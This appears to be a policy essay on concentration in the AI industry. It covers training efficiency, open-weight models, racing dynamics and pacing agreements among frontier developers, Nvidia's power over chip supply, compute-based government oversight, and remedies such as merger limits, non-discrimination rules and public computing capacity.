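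Data may matter more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Together, they made it 44 times as efficient over six years, a gain of slightly less than twofold a year. This is far below sixfold a year, perhaps because the leading developers keep their best methods and data secret. It could also be because Patel and Han's largest run used a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, and they studied only the first stage of training. If secret data explains much of the difference, a newcomer can't reach the frontier just by buying chips.

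Earlier research reached mixed conclusions about how this affects market concentration. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive while each additional customer costs little to serve. Their argument is weaker now that running models costs so much and no company has enough chips to serve the whole market.

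*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. More organisations can afford a given model, but the largest developers can use the same improvement to build something better. Followers therefore get more capable every year without necessarily getting closer to the leaders. Open-weight models have since fit this pattern well, matching old closed models much sooner but remaining two or three releases behind.

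### The case for many developers

Huang's warning about relying on a single model holds even though he profits from open models, and it applies to bad updates as well as attacks. But multiple models aren't independent safeguards if developers copied them from the same base model or trained them on each other's answers.

A dominant developer would also have a lot of private power. If its models did most of a country's programming, legal drafting and scientific research, it could raise prices, refuse to serve a competitor, or build its political preferences into the models' answers, and its customers would have no other supplier to switch to. Its executives could use a new model for months before outsiders knew it existed. Citizens have some control over a government through elections and courts, but very little over a private company's internal models.

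Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking permission. Axios quoted Huang as saying that independent researchers can find weaknesses in open models and build defences against them. Researchers who have the weights can run any test, look inside the network and publish unwelcome results, while those who use a closed model over the internet see only its answers and can lose access at any time.

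Closed developers can allow some scrutiny too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would see what no download could reveal, such as unreleased models and how the company divides its computing power. But unless a law requires the arrangement, Anthropic can choose the evaluators and end their access.

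### The case for fewer leading developers

Developers in a close race have less time for safety tests. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by taking less care. Adding teams can increase the danger, because each team expects to lose if it is careful. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, but real developers can earn billions from second place, so they may be under less pressure to neglect safety.

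A small group can also agree more easily to slow down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to Kaplan, each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss does not reflect the capabilities models gain in later training. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a speed limit that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants in law and notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

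Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping such a promise, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three developers, 60% with ten, and 21% with thirty. In practice, one developer's cheating would probably lead others to cheat, so a large group might do even worse.

A lead also gives people time to prepare, as it did when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, which roughly limits how long such a head start can last. A developer can't take back a dangerous model's parameters after publishing them. Huang told Axios that withholding Mythos achieved little because people could use open models anyway, but that is persuasive only if those models can find the same flaws.

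Having few developers does not guarantee caution. Two companies can race as hard as ten, and an agreement to delay new models could also protect the companies that sign it from competition. Still, a few leaders with many followers half a year behind would combine some benefits of concentration and wide access. The lag would allow time to fix problems, and researchers could later examine open models of similar ability. The AI industry looks roughly like this now. Cheap models mostly add followers, so they threaten safety agreements less than a dozen new frontier developers would. They would become a greater threat if the lag shrank to weeks or if society needed years to prepare.

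### When many models run on one company's chips

In announcing the Hugging Face purchase, Huang wrote that open weights help distribute AI leadership "across companies, institutions and communities". A sceptic could reply that open weights move power from model developers to Nvidia. If a thousand organisations can train or adapt models but all need Nvidia's next chip, Nvidia can use delivery dates, investments and loan guarantees to influence which of them grow, even if it never interferes with their models.

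Nvidia's power would still differ from a dominant developer's. A developer that sells access over the internet can see its customers' requests, change its model overnight or cut someone off. Nvidia has much less control over a chip once it has sold it, and customers can keep using old chips for years. Its power is mainly over what customers can do next. Widely available models therefore reduce private power over AI's daily use, even if every copy runs on an Nvidia GPU, but they do much less to reduce private power over who reaches the frontier.

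Competition from other chips limits this power more directly. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its computing costs before installing any of Google's TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to use them. A start-up that needs 500 chips can't make the same threat.

### A point of control for governments

Governments can regulate chips more easily than algorithms or files of parameters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, gives several reasons. Large groups of chips need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity, officials can count the chips and stop their delivery, and only a few companies can make them. A government that wants to slow a dangerous project therefore has only a few suppliers to instruct. It could also require data centres to report very large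 training runs, or to refuse any that lack a licence.

The same control can concentrate political power. The US government can already decide which companies in Riyadh or Jakarta get the best chips. People who trust it more than private developers may welcome that, while other countries may see American control as a single point of failure. Sastry and colleagues warned that careless rules could invade privacy and centralise power.

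More efficient training weakens the control. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online comment on Kaplan's figures, calls them bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. One such proposal would let developers publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If 49,000 H100s can train a frontier model in a month, 4,900 could do it in ten months, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more computing power.

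Officials can set a lower threshold. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which would take more than five years to do 10²⁶ operations. But a low threshold covers many more data centres and makes hiding one more worthwhile. Governments would also keep some control after training, because running a dangerous model on a huge scale would still require many chips.

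Custom chips reduce Nvidia's power much more than the US government's. Epoch AI found that Google's lead in computing power came from its own TPUs, which made up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 in January 2026 and that Meta plans to install its most advanced chip in large numbers in late 2027. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would not cover these chips, but the US government can also regulate Google, Microsoft and Meta, and TSMC makes most of the advanced chips.

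Huawei is a bigger problem for Washington because it answers to the Chinese government. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Huawei has sold few accelerators abroad, according to Epoch AI, because most countries can buy better American chips and because the United States has threatened Huawei's customers with penalties. If Washington denied chips to friendly countries, it would give them a reason to buy from Huawei. An agreement to limit frontier training would eventually need China's consent, even if only a few companies supplied the rest of the world.

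### What governments could do about concentration

Limits on mergers can stop concentration from getting worse. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares to the Herfindahl index. If Microsoft bought CoreWeave, the ownership index would rise by 2 × 17 × 4, or 136 points. Under the 2023 guidelines, a rise above 100 is significant, but the total would still be about 1,410, below the level at which a merger is usually presumed harmful. Hugging Face doesn't sell chips, so Nvidia's purchase of it would add nothing to the chip index, and officials would have to base any challenge on their other concerns.

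Merger rules do little about the market position Nvidia built by selling its own products, and they may miss licensing-and-hiring deals like those with Groq and Poolside. Officials could require companies to report such deals, along with large investments in their customers.

A non-discrimination rule would address Nvidia's existing power by requiring it to offer comparable customers the same prices and delivery times, whether or not they bought its networking equipment or used AMD's chips. An auditor could check compliance against the records of orders and forecasts. The United States imposed a similar rule on railways in 1887, when it banned them from giving some customers unfair preference.

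The rule would be hard to design during a shortage. Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips, Amazon wants 90 and a group of start-ups wants 60. If everyone gets the same fraction of their order, Amazon gets 60 chips and the start-ups get 40. But if Amazon doubles its order to 180, it gets 75 and the start-ups get 25. Regulators could require deposits to discourage inflated orders, but Amazon can afford deposits more easily than a start-up can.

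A strict rule might also stop Nvidia from favouring neoclouds or guaranteeing their loans, which could leave hyperscalers owning even more of the world's computing power. Regulators who want to spread ownership might therefore ban Nvidia from penalising customers who use competing chips but still let it help small buyers.

Public computing capacity would be the most direct way to spread the use of AI computing power. A government can buy accelerators and lend them to universities, start-ups and safety researchers who can't get short contracts elsewhere. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators, which together provide about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of that year. That is enough for many academic experiments and for studying open-weight models trained by others, but far too little to compete with the leading AI developers.

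In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in a few weeks, though without the research behind leading companies' models. If governments fill such centres with Nvidia's GPUs, more organisations will be able to use large amounts of computing power, but chip supply will become more concentrated. Governments could avoid this by buying some accelerators from AMD or smaller companies and paying engineers to make common software run well on them.
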